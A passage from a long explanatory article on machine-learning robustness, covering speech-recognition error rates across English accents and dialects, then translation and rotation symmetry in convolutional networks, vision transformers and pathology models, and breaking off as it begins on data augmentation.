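The 61% for pronunciation is a share of the errors that the two listeners could attribute to dialect, which excludes errors due to noise or overlapping speech. The figure also doesn't show that an unusual vowel is harder to recognise than an unusual word, since vowels occur in nearly every word and dialect words such as "bairn" are rare.

In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), Whisper correctly transcribed 86% of the words that were the same in dialect and standard German, and 75% of those that differed only in pronunciation or word form. When speakers used a different word altogether, it was correct 37% of the time.

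Grammar can be a large source of error. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) compares pronunciation with the omission of "is" or "are", as in "she nice", and finds that the omission appears to do more harm. According to the paper, a rare feature with a large effect can still add less to the total error than a common one with a small effect. For example, a feature that affects one word in 100 and raises the chance of an error there by 50 percentage points adds 0.5 points to the word error rate, while one that affects 20 words in 100 and raises the chance by 10 points adds 2. Developers who want the lowest overall word error rate would start with the common feature, but this would leave some sentences almost unintelligible.

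Changing a speaker's dialect to standard English matters for some uses of a transcript but not for others. Someone who asks a voice assistant about "me account" loses nothing if the transcript reads "my account", but a linguist or a court may need the exact words. WER against a verbatim transcript counts both "my account" and "New Orleans" as errors, so it overstates how much dialect reduces the system's usefulness to some users.

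### Fourteen accents in one benchmark

The best-known measurement of unequal error rates is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A gap remained when both groups spoke identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar couldn't explain all of the difference.

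Those systems are now obsolete. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison. The speech-technology company AppTek recruited 156 people with 14 English accents to act out unscripted calls between customers and agents about banking, travel, insurance and similar subjects. They used their own laptops, phones and tablets, mostly in quiet homes. AppTek commissioned the recordings for testing and kept them private until 2026, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on them, which is harder to guarantee for older public test sets.

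The team ran 12 models with downloadable weights on the 129 hours of speech. The table gives WER in per cent.

| Accent | Average of 12 models | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper Large v2 | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| General American | 7.1 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Southern American | 8.8 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Irish | 9.4 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| Canadian | 9.9 | 6.9 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
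| African American | 10.1 | 7.2 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| British | 11.7 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 16.6 |
| South African | 11.9 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Welsh | 12.1 | 9.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Mexican | 12.2 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 |
| Indian | 13.9 | 10.3 | 33.0 | 11.9 |
| Scottish | 14.1 | 11.1 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Chinese | 14.6 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 20.1 |
| Singaporean | 14.8 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 18.0 |

The models' average word error rate (WER) was about twice as high for Singaporean as for general American speakers. Every model did best on Australian English, and each had a WER at least 2.2 times as high on its worst accent. The gap between best and worst accents was 6.4 percentage points for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate model overall, and 23.7 points for Whisper Large v2, because it did exceptionally badly on Indian English. Without that result, the average WER for Indian English would be 12.2% instead of 13.9%.

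Beck and colleagues conclude that models with better average accuracy don't have smaller relative gaps between accents. They compare a gap of 26% for Canary-1B with one of 48% for the more accurate Parakeet v3, but their table gives 126% and 148%, so the 26% and 48% figures each seem to be 100 points too low. The table also provides some evidence against their conclusion. In the six models with the lowest average word error rate, the error rate on the worst accent was on average 2.4 times that on the best, compared with 2.9 times in the other six. Among these twelve models, the more accurate ones therefore tended to be somewhat more even across accents, though all of them still had much higher error rates on some accents than on others.

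Small differences in WER between accents may not be caused by the accents themselves. Canadian speakers had a WER 2.8 points higher than general American speakers, although the two accents are very similar. With only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, a few fast talkers or poor microphones can shift an average by that much. The same could explain the 3-point difference between African American and general American speakers. That difference is much smaller than the 16-point gap in 2020, but the recordings, speakers and systems all differ, so comparing them doesn't measure progress.

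Most of the models need short clips, and how software splits a long call can matter more than the accent. Whisper Large v3 had an average WER of 10.7% when people marked the boundaries by hand, 15.0% with an automatic tool that detects pauses, which the team used for the table above, and 42.9% when the audio was cut every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% under every method.

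### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

A newer model can be better on average but worse for some speakers. In the AppTek results, Whisper Large v3 had a lower average WER than v2 but did worse on seven of the 14 accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025. They tested the systems on eight datasets, drawn from four collections of accented English, that the developers had not used in their own tests.

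For each dataset, the team found the accent with the highest average WER and subtracted the WER for a standard accent:

gap = WER(hardest accent) − WER(standard accent)

The standard was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the other. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap was smallest between Irish and southern British English, at 9 percentage points, and largest between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US English, at 26 points.

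The rank correlation between a system's release date and its gap measures whether the gap shrank over time. A value of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. The decline was statistically significant in two of the eight datasets, OpenSLR-83 (−0.75) and L2-Arctic (−0.60). On L2-Arctic, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR-83, the gap grew again with the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the four-year average of about 9 points.

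This is good evidence that progress has been unreliable, but weaker evidence that there has been none. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate decline could go undetected. The systems also had different purposes. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and on one set of English sentences, its WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than that of the system released before it. A company choosing the best available recogniser would not have switched to MMS. Always choosing the hardest accent also overstates the gap a typical speaker would experience.

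Metzger and colleagues found that when a later system did worse than an earlier one, the word error rate rose more on average for the hardest accent than for the standard accent in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. Part of this is arithmetic, because a change that increases all errors by half raises a word error rate of 4% by 2 points and one of 30% by 15.

They blame the tests that developers use. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations on English datasets in these systems' technical reports took accent diversity into account. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), the most common academic benchmark is LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of people reading audiobooks. A developer who tests a new model only on such data would notice if it got worse for mainstream speakers but might release a model that had become much worse for others.

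LibriSpeech is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of an accent. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dahal and Dahal, 2026) reports a WER of 38% for Whisper Large on 57 Nepali speakers, compared with a published 3% on LibriSpeech. But the Nepali speakers recorded different sentences, many with technical vocabulary, on their own devices, and an AI model wrote the reference transcripts for their spontaneous answers. Dahal and Dahal acknowledge that accent can't explain all of the 35-point difference.

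### Human listeners

People also find unfamiliar accents hard to understand, so a recogniser's lower accuracy on some accents doesn't by itself show that it could do better. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers from Belgium. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better. The most accurate recogniser was Google Telephony, a commercial system for phone calls.

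Two student projects by members of the team compared speech recognisers with human listeners. In Huisman (2026), *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, 20 adults each transcribed 40 clips of children aged 7 to 11. Google Telephony and a Conformer trained on Dutch speech did about as well as the adults. Parents and carers did no better than people with little experience of children's speech. *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech* (Popa) reports a lower WER for the recognisers than for Dutch listeners. The listeners tended to make guesses that fitted the context, while the recognisers more often inserted unrelated words.

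The conditions favoured the machines in some respects. Huisman's listeners heard each clip once and had to type what they remembered, and WER counts a forgotten word as an error just like a misheard one. Trained transcribers produced the reference transcripts and other people checked them, so careful human listening remained the standard. For Flemish speech, a listener from the speaker's own region would be a better test than a Dutch listener of whether the recogniser missed audible information. The team also warns that results for the chosen clips differed from those for the full collection.

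*Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compares Whisper with 75 English listeners on 300 sentences spoken in US and Spanish accents. Accent affected Whisper and the listeners to a similar degree, but they used sentence context differently.

These results are compatible with the persistent gaps in *Connecting the Dots*. A recogniser can match a listener who doesn't know an accent and still work less well for people with that accent than for other speakers. Unlike most listeners, it could also be trained on thousands of hours of that accent.

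### Separating accent from acoustics

Accented speakers in a public dataset may also have worse microphones or noisier rooms. The British bank NatWest avoided this problem in CavaBench, a test of spoken bank queries published in *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, October 2026). Ninety people in a quiet setting read aloud queries such as questions about spending at a particular shop. The team then altered the recordings with software, so the content stayed the same while the recording conditions changed, as with the Stockholm slides on five scanners.

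| Condition | What the software added | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 6.0% |
| Reverberation | Echo that takes 0.3 to 0.8 seconds to fade | 9.8% |
| Noise | Noise, music or background talk | 11.8% |
| Telephony | The narrow frequency range of a phone line | 12.9% |
| Overlap | Competing speakers | 20.0% |
| Environment | Combined effects of device, compression and a quieter voice | 28.6% |

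At the worst noise setting, −5 decibels, the noise had about three times the power of the speech. The conditions are simulated, which makes them synthetic shifts as Taori and colleagues define the term, and a real kitchen or train might affect the models differently. Developers can prepare models for many of the simulated conditions by adding noise and echo to the training data.

The researchers tested 11 configurations of recognisers, three of which they had trained further on British bank queries. They divided the speakers into Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British groups. In ten configurations, the gap in WER between the easiest and hardest groups was 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, averaged over all conditions. The acoustics mattered far more than the accent for these queries, as going from clean audio to the hardest condition added 22.6 points.

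Among NatWest's speakers, the "other British" group, which includes Welsh, Northern Irish, Yorkshire and Manchester speakers, had the highest word error rate (WER) in eight configurations, southern English speakers in two, and Scottish speakers in only one. Scottish speakers had the lowest WER in four. In AppTek's calls, by contrast, Scottish speakers had a higher WER than British, Irish or Welsh speakers. One likely reason for the difference is that NatWest's speakers read from a prompt, so they couldn't use Scottish words or grammar. Self-reported accents also vary in strength, and each group had only 20 to 26 speakers.

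The way audio is supplied to a model can affect its accuracy on one accent more than on others. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 11.4% for Scottish speakers when it received each recording whole, but 22.2% when it received the audio in one-second chunks, as a live assistant might supply it. Chunking raised the WER for the other groups by only 1.1 to 2.6 points. This was the only configuration that failed on Scottish speech, and a bank that tested the model only on complete recordings would have missed the problem.

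### One wrong word in a bank query

NatWest's test assistant passes the transcript to a language model, which turns it into an instruction for the bank's software. The instruction has five fields, including the time period, a filter such as a shop's name, and any comparison the customer wants. The team counted an instruction as correct only if all five fields were right.

If a customer asks, "How much did I spend in the last sixty days?" and the recogniser writes "sixteen" for "sixty", only one word in ten is wrong, but the customer gets a confident answer about the wrong period. Haq and colleagues found that recognisers repeatedly confused "sixty" with "sixteen" or "six". They transcribed "last quarter" word for word only 43% of the time and occasionally wrote "last water".

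Other errors stop the assistant from acting. A recogniser turned one speaker's question about the previous year's spending at Tesco into "Hi Monte Santesco last year", which contains no recognisable shop or question, so the assistant did nothing and the customer at least knew to try again.

Even with clean audio, 22% of the instructions were wrong. The recogniser may not have caused all of these errors, because the language model can also produce a wrong instruction from a correct transcript. Configurations with a lower WER tended to produce more correct instructions (a correlation of −0.93), so WER is a reasonable first guide when choosing a recogniser, but it can be misleading. With loud competing speech, Qwen3-ASR in one-second chunks had a WER of 49.8%, the worst in the study, yet 67% of the resulting instructions were correct. Most of its errors were extra filler words, and it preserved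 words such as "groceries" more often than some recognisers with a lower WER.

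## Translation and rotation symmetry built into the network

Moving or turning an image is a simple operation on its pixels, unlike a change of accent or stain, so developers can design a network whose output is equivariant or invariant to it. The property then holds for every input, including images unlike any in the training data. Ordinary image networks have this property only partly, even for sideways shifts of a single pixel.

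### Why convolution follows a shift

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. If f is the image and ψ the filter, the output at position x is

(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − x)

where the sum runs over all pixel positions y. Now move the image by t, so that the pixel at y has the value that was at y − t. Replacing y by y + t in the sum only changes how we number the pixels, and it gives

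Σ f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)) = (f ⋆ ψ)(x − t)

This is the old output moved by t, so the layer is equivariant to translation. This holds because the layer uses the same weights at every position. Applying the same operation separately at each position, such as setting negative values to zero, also preserves equivariance, and so does stacking such layers. Equivariance fails at the edges of the image, where content enters or leaves.

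A classifier needs invariance, which it can get by averaging the last layer's output over all positions. After a shift, the same numbers appear in different places, so their average is unchanged. Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that such a network would recognise an object anywhere in the image, even if every training example had it in the centre. The argument also holds for speech, since a word spoken a second later makes the same pattern further along the spectrogram.

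### How downsampling breaks the symmetry

Most convolutional networks shrink the image several times between input and output, because processing every layer at full resolution would take too much computation. One common method, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small block. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a single row of values to show that shifting the input can change the output. Max-pooling 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 in pairs gives 0,1,0,1. If the row moves by one place, the pairs change and the result is 1,1,1,1. Averaging at the end doesn't remove the difference, because the averages are 0.5 and 1.

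Max-pooling combines two steps, and only the second breaks equivariance. The first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs. If the row 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 wraps around at its end, this gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1. The second step keeps every other value, which leaves either 0,1,0,1 or 1,1,1,1 depending on where it starts. Shifting the input by one place switches the result from one to the other. This is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards when the frames are too far apart to capture the motion.

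Zhang reduces the problem by blurring the values between the two steps. If each value is replaced by a weighted average of itself (½) and its two neighbours (¼ each), the row becomes 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, repeated. Keeping every other value now gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two results still differ, but by less than before, and both average 0.75.

In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, blurring raised the share of images that got the same label at two different positions by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the blur's strength. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which Zhang had not expected, since blurring removes information. The strongest blur also cut the error rate on artificially corrupted images from 60.6% to 58.1%.

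### One-pixel shifts

To measure how often the lack of invariance matters, Azulay and Weiss changed 1,000 photographs by one pixel and compared the predictions of six pretrained networks before and after. When they shifted an ordinary crop of the photograph, the top prediction changed in 5% to 14% of cases for VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. When they first shrank the photograph and placed it on a larger background, the figure reached 30% for some networks. People could hardly see the difference between the two versions of a photograph.

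One of the six networks, InceptionResNetV2, shrinks the image about 60-fold in each direction. It is therefore guaranteed to be invariant only to shifts by multiples of about 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or about one in 3,600 possible shifts. In practice, the networks were almost invariant for photographs that resembled the training images and much less so for unusual ones. This suggests that they had learned invariance for familiar images instead of getting it from their architecture, which would make it unreliable at a new hospital or in a new city.

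Azulay and Weiss also tested Zhang's blurred networks and found that blurring only partly fixed the problem. With the shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time, because a later nonlinear step can undo the benefit of blurring. In their example, blurring and downsampling a single bright pixel gives 0,4,4,0, or 1,6,1,0 if the pixel starts one place to the left. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next layer sets every value below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6.

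A network without downsampling was perfectly invariant in their tests on tiny images, with about the same accuracy as an ordinary one. For larger images, this usually takes too much computation. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes a method that needs less, which chooses which values to keep based on the values themselves. In Zhang's example, a rule that kept the set with the larger total would choose 1,1,1,1 both before and after the shift. This gives exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts if the image wraps around, but a real camera can also move by a fraction of a pixel.

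### Shifts in vision transformers

A vision transformer typically starts by cutting the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This is equivalent to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, so it downsamples heavily in a single step. Shifting the image by one pixel changes the content of every patch. The network also adds a code for each patch's position, which makes the features depend on the patch's location in the image.

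*Lost in Translation* (2024) gives examples from DINOv2, the network trained on everyday photographs that did well on the robustness index for tissue. As an object moves sideways, the probability DINOv2 assigns to the correct label repeatedly rises and falls, which the paper attributes to the non-overlapping patches. In other examples, shifting an image by one pixel changes its closest match among stored images, as judged by DINOv2 or OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

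Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, removed the causes one by one. They replaced the single large downsampling step with several small ones, each after a blur, and dropped the position codes. They also had to change attention, the operation that lets patches exchange information. For each patch, attention computes three lists of numbers, which form the rows of the tables Q, K and V. Standard attention compares every pair of patches and applies a nonlinear function called softmax to the results, which breaks equivariance for shifts by part of a patch. A simpler version computes

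output = Q (KᵀV)

Each entry of KᵀV is a sum over all positions, so shifting the image leaves it unchanged. Because Q shifts with the image, the output does too. Michaeli and Soudry used a variant with the same property from XCiT, an existing transformer.

| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Same prediction after whole-pixel shift | Same prediction after half-pixel shift | Accuracy at the worst shift | Training time |
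|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Content-based downsampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The "worst shift" is the most harmful shift of up to 3 pixels, in half-pixel steps. The repair barely reduced accuracy, but training took seven times as long. In these tests, pixels that left one side of the image reappeared on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera. When content moved out of view instead, the alias-free model was less exact but still more robust than five other transformers.

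### Adding quarter turns

Convolution is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that detects edges that get brighter towards the right stops responding when the image is rotated a quarter turn, because those edges now get brighter towards the top. An ordinary network has to learn a separate filter for each direction. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) instead generates the rotated filters from one set of weights.

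The first layer applies each filter in four orientations, so each filter produces four output maps instead of one. Suppose a filter subtracts the brightness on one side of a patch from that on the other, and the brightness rises by 5 towards the right.

| | Filter facing right | Facing up | Facing left | Facing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| After a quarter turn anticlockwise | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

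The second row has the same numbers as the first, shifted by one place. Across a whole image, each map also rotates by a quarter turn, so the layer is equivariant to this rotation.

The general proof closely follows the one for shifts. Let g be any combination of a quarter turn and a shift, and g⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. The layer computes

(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

If g is only a shift, this is ordinary convolution. If we transform the image by u, f(y) becomes f(u⁻¹y). Replacing y by uy then gives

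Σ f(u⁻¹y) ψ(g⁻¹y) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹uy) = (f ⋆ ψ)(u⁻¹g)

which is the old output, transformed by u. The replacement is valid because a quarter turn maps the square pixel grid onto itself, so the sum contains the same pixels in another order.

From the second layer on, both the input and the filters have an orientation channel with four entries at each position. To rotate a filter, the software turns its spatial grid and shifts its four orientation entries by one place. The layer can then detect combinations, such as an edge facing right beside an edge facing up, which form a corner, and it detects the same corner in all four orientations.

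The last step pools over the four orientations, for example by keeping the largest value, which is 5 in both rows of the table above. The result is a single map that turns with the image, which is what outlining a tumour requires. If the network has to give a diagnosis, which should not change when the image turns, it also pools over positions to make the output invariant.

Pooling over orientations too early discards useful information, because without the directions of two edges a network can't distinguish a corner from a straight line. Cohen and Welling tested this on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of them, a network that pooled over orientations after every layer 3.21%, and one that pooled only at the end 2.28%. Lin and colleagues found that equivariance declined with depth in an ordinary classifier but tends to recover in the later layers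 of networks that draw outlines.

The extra orientations take more computation. Suppose an ordinary layer turns 64 maps into 64 others. A rotating layer with 32 filters has the same number of weights, because each filter has separate weights for the four orientations of each input channel. But applying each filter in four orientations turns 128 maps into 128 others, which takes four times as many multiplications. Including mirror images doubles the number of orientations to eight.

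The constraint can help even when the data have no exact symmetry. Objects in the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs are usually upright, yet building in symmetry under quarter turns and mirror reflections reduced a 44-layer network's error from 9.45% to 6.46%. When the networks with and without this constraint also trained on mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the photographs, the constraint reduced the error from 5.61% to 4.94%. It probably helps because edges and textures occur in many orientations even if whole objects don't.

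### Turning a filter by any angle

Tissue can lie at any angle on a slide, and a turn of 30 degrees puts most pixels between the points of the grid. Steerable filters avoid this problem by defining the filter as a smooth function, which software can turn before sampling it at the pixels. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, write such a filter as

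φ(δ) = v₁φ₁(δ) + v₂φ₂(δ) + … + v_Kφ_K(δ)

where δ is a position relative to the filter's centre, the functions φ₁ to φ_K are fixed in advance and the network learns only the weights v₁ to v_K.

For an edge detector, two functions are enough. If one measures how fast brightness rises towards the right and the other how fast it rises towards the top, the response in direction θ is

response(θ) = cos θ · (rightward response) + sin θ · (upward response)

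If the two basis functions give responses of 3 and 4, the filter's response at 30 degrees is 0.87 × 3 + 0.5 × 4, or 4.6. The network computes only two convolutions and can then calculate the response at every angle without rotating the image or the filter. More complicated filters need more basis functions.

A network can be built to handle a fixed number of rotation angles or all of them. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) lists designs for quarter turns on square grids, sixth turns on hexagonal grids, any chosen number of equal angles, and continuous rotation. *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues, 2020) applied a discrete set of rotations to tissue images, and *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020) combines steerable filters with group convolution. With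 more angles, the network has more maps to store and process. Even with continuous rotation, equivariance is exact only for a perfectly smooth image, because sampling on pixels adds a small error that shrinks as the pixels get finer.

### Averaging over turned copies

Developers can make any network exactly invariant without redesigning its layers by averaging its outputs over every transformed copy of the input, as in the earlier formula for four quarter turns. Including mirror images brings the number of copies to eight.

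Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, note that if the data have this symmetry, the average is the invariant function closest to the original network. But averaging requires running the network eight times per image. It can also make correct predictions wrong, as well as fix wrong ones, because seven wrong outputs can outweigh a correct one.

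### Turning the input to a standard pose

Another way to make a network invariant to rotation is canonicalization, which rotates each image to a standard orientation before the network processes it. All rotated versions of an image end up in the same orientation, so the network gives them the same output, and it only has to run once per image.

A tiny change in the image can completely change the pose that the rule chooses. Suppose a rule turns each tissue patch so that its darkest nucleus is at the top. If two nuclei on opposite sides are almost equally dark, a little noise can change which is darker, and the patch flips by 180 degrees. The network that receives the turned patch is not itself invariant to rotation, so its tumour probability might jump from 0.7 to 0.4. A different rule would have the same problem on other images. In many cases no rule avoids such jumps altogether, according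 to *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025).

Lin and Levie make the pose depend on the network as well as the image. For each class, their method searches for the angle at which the network is most confident of that class:

F_class(x) = the maximum of f_class(R_θ x) over all angles θ

Here R_θ rotates the image by θ, and the predicted class is the one with the highest maximum. Lin and Levie compare taking the maximum over angles to turning a sheet of paper to check whether the picture on it shows a horse. If the picture doesn't look like a horse at any angle, it probably isn't one.

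The result is invariant because turning the image beforehand only changes the order in which the angles are scored. It is also continuous, because if a small change in the image alters the score at every angle by at most 0.01, the maximum also changes by at most 0.01. The chosen angle may still jump, but only between angles with almost the same score, so the output hardly changes. In the example of the two nuclei, the tumour score would stay near 0.7, or be higher if another angle scored better.

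The network is also trained on the chosen poses, so it never has to recognise an upside-down horse. Searching over angles takes more computation than applying a fixed rule. In Lin and Levie's experiments, the method outperformed fixed poses, equivariant architectures and training on rotated examples. These experiments covered molecules, proteins and three-dimensional point clouds, so they don't show how well the method would work on tissue slides.

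### Tissue slides, which have no natural "up"

Tissue is a good test of built-in rotation symmetry because a section's orientation on the glass doesn't affect the diagnosis. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018) applied Cohen and Welling's method to lymph nodes with and without breast cancer. They cut 327,680 small patches from the Camelyon16 slides and trained networks to detect tumour tissue in them.

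| Network | Weights | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With quarter turns and mirror images built in | 119,000 | 89.8% | 0.963 |
| Ordinary | 128,000 | 87.6% | 0.955 |
| Ordinary, trained on turned and mirrored copies | 128,000 | 88.1% | 0.951 |
| Larger ordinary, trained on turned and mirrored copies | 902,000 | 87.2% | 0.946 |

The team also measured how well the networks located tumours on whole slides, scoring each network by the share of tumours it found, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms. Trained on all the slides, the symmetric network scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 81.7. With an eighth of the slides, the scores were 60.7 and 55.4. Veeling and colleagues conclude that symmetry helps most when data are scarce. That is plausible, but the gap was only about 1.5 points with half or a quarter of the slides, and the confidence intervals overlap widely throughout.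 All the slides came from the same two centres, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would carry over to a new hospital.

Vision transformers have since become the usual basis for pathology models. In *Equi-ViT*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) built rotation symmetry into the first stage of a vision transformer, using filters made of concentric rings, which look the same after any rotation. They trained several networks to distinguish nine types of tissue in bowel samples, without any rotated examples, and tested them on images rotated in steps of 10 degrees.

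| Network | Accuracy, original images | Average accuracy, all angles | Standard deviation across angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 93.7% | 87.3% | 5.1 |
| Convolutional, group convolution | 93.8% | 92.5% | 3.5 |
| Convolutional, ring filters | 95.6% | 95.2% | 0.2 |
| Ordinary transformer | 88.2% | 83.1% | 6.9 |
| Transformer, group convolution in first stage | 85.5% | 74.5% | 5.1 |
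| Transformer, ring filters in first stage (Equi-ViT) | 87.0% | 86.8% | 0.6 |

Ring filters made both kinds of network much steadier. Group convolution helped the convolutional network, but the transformer did worse with it than an ordinary transformer. Chen, Du and colleagues suggest that this is because group convolution's symmetry covers only certain angles. That can't be the whole explanation, since group convolution worked well in the convolutional network. The transformer's other layers have no built-in rotation symmetry, which may matter more. Ring filters don't always work well either. When the team used one large ring filter instead of two smaller ones in sequence, average accuracy across angles fell to 74.3%.

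These networks were small by current standards, and the ordinary ones were at a disadvantage because they were trained without rotated examples. Foundation models train on millions of patches, usually with random rotations and flips. To test whether such models still benefit from enforced symmetry, Chen, Foit and colleagues averaged predictions over the eight rotated and flipped copies of each patch. Across four datasets, this raised the average accuracy of nine pathology models by 0.30 percentage points and that of six general-purpose models by 1.28 points. Averaging corrected 1.6 predictions for every one it made wrong. A network with the eight symmetries built in gained nothing on average, as expected from the theory.

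The pathology models gave the same answer before and after averaging for 97.0% of patches, compared with 91.2% for the general-purpose models. They were more stable because they separated the classes better, so turning a patch rarely moved its representation far enough to cross the boundary into another class. Elphick and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, had found that pretraining on rotated images brings the representations of turned copies closer together. In the new tests, however, the copies were almost equally close in both groups, with an average similarity of 0.953 for pathology models and 0.942 for the others, where 1 means identical.

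This kind of stability depends on the task. A model that clearly separates common tissue types could still give different answers at different angles when two diagnoses look alike. An exactly equivariant network doesn't have this weakness for the rotations in its group.

Running the model eight times per patch is hard to justify for a gain of 0.30 points, but a laboratory could average only when the model is uncertain. On a dataset with 31 tissue classes, averaging for only the most uncertain 21% of patches kept about 85% of the gain and took about 2.5 runs per patch. Averaging made no measurable difference to whole-slide diagnoses, because the model that combines hundreds or thousands of patches into one result already evens out the small changes caused by rotating a patch.

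Stain had a much larger effect than orientation. On one set of bowel images, the pathology models averaged 94.0% when software had standardised the colours and 86.9% when it had not. Averaging over rotated copies added only about 0.3 points in either case. A hospital whose slides come from an unfamiliar laboratory will therefore gain little from rotation symmetry alone.

### When exact symmetry is wrong

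Left and right matter on a chest X-ray. The heart normally lies mostly on the left, but in the rare condition dextrocardia it lies on the right. The mirror image of a normal chest can look much like dextrocardia, so a network that is invariant to mirroring can't reliably tell them apart. It also can't identify which lung has collapsed, which a doctor must know before inserting a drain.

Making the network equivariant, so that it swaps "left" and "right" in its output whenever the image is mirrored, would not solve the problem. A mirrored chest with a collapsed left lung has its heart on the wrong side, unlike a normal chest with a collapsed right lung. Mirrored road scenes are unrealistic in the same way. Invariance to quarter turns would do less harm, because the organs keep their positions relative to one another, but it would bring little benefit, since hospitals normally store chest X-rays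 upright. Tolerance of a few degrees of tilt would be more useful.

King, Mixon and colleagues (2026), in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks*, designed a network for images where a small rotation should matter little but a large one can change the answer. Their simplest example is the digit 6, which remains a 6 when it tilts slightly but becomes a 9 after half a turn. They also studied forecasting whether a tropical cyclone will strengthen rapidly. A storm's movement makes it lopsided, so its orientation helps the forecast, though a small rotation should make little difference.

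Their network applies each filter at many angles but takes the maximum only over neighbouring angles. With filters every 30 degrees, it could pool the twelve responses in four groups of three. A small turn then often leaves the largest response in the same group, while a half turn moves it to another. The team proved limits on how much a small transformation can change each pooled value. The network did better than convolutional networks trained on transformed copies in tests on synthetic data with few training examples.

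The appropriate symmetry may also be something other than rotation. Tan and colleagues compared small structures in several image collections and found that they matched one another better under a learned family of transformations than under strict rotations. They therefore let the network learn this family during training. They prove that finer pixels bring the remaining error toward zero only if the network learns the right transformation for the data, so the guarantee still depends on the training images.

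## Learning a symmetry from transformed training examples

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples. To teach a network that tissue has no natural orientation, a developer randomly rotates and mirrors each image patch during training and keeps its label. The network's architecture is unchanged and does not force it to give every copy the same answer, so it has to learn to do so from the examples.

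### Averaging the loss over copies

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of a loss L(θ, x) over n training examples, where the loss measures how wrong the model is. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that augmentation minimises a different quantity:

(1/n) Σᵢ [average over g of L(θ, gxᵢ)]

Here g runs over the transformations in the symmetry group. Software usually draws one random transformation each time it trains the network on an example, instead of computing the inner average. Over many steps, these draws approximate that average.

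A square tissue patch has eight positions: four quarter turns and their mirror images. Suppose a half-trained network has these losses on two patches.

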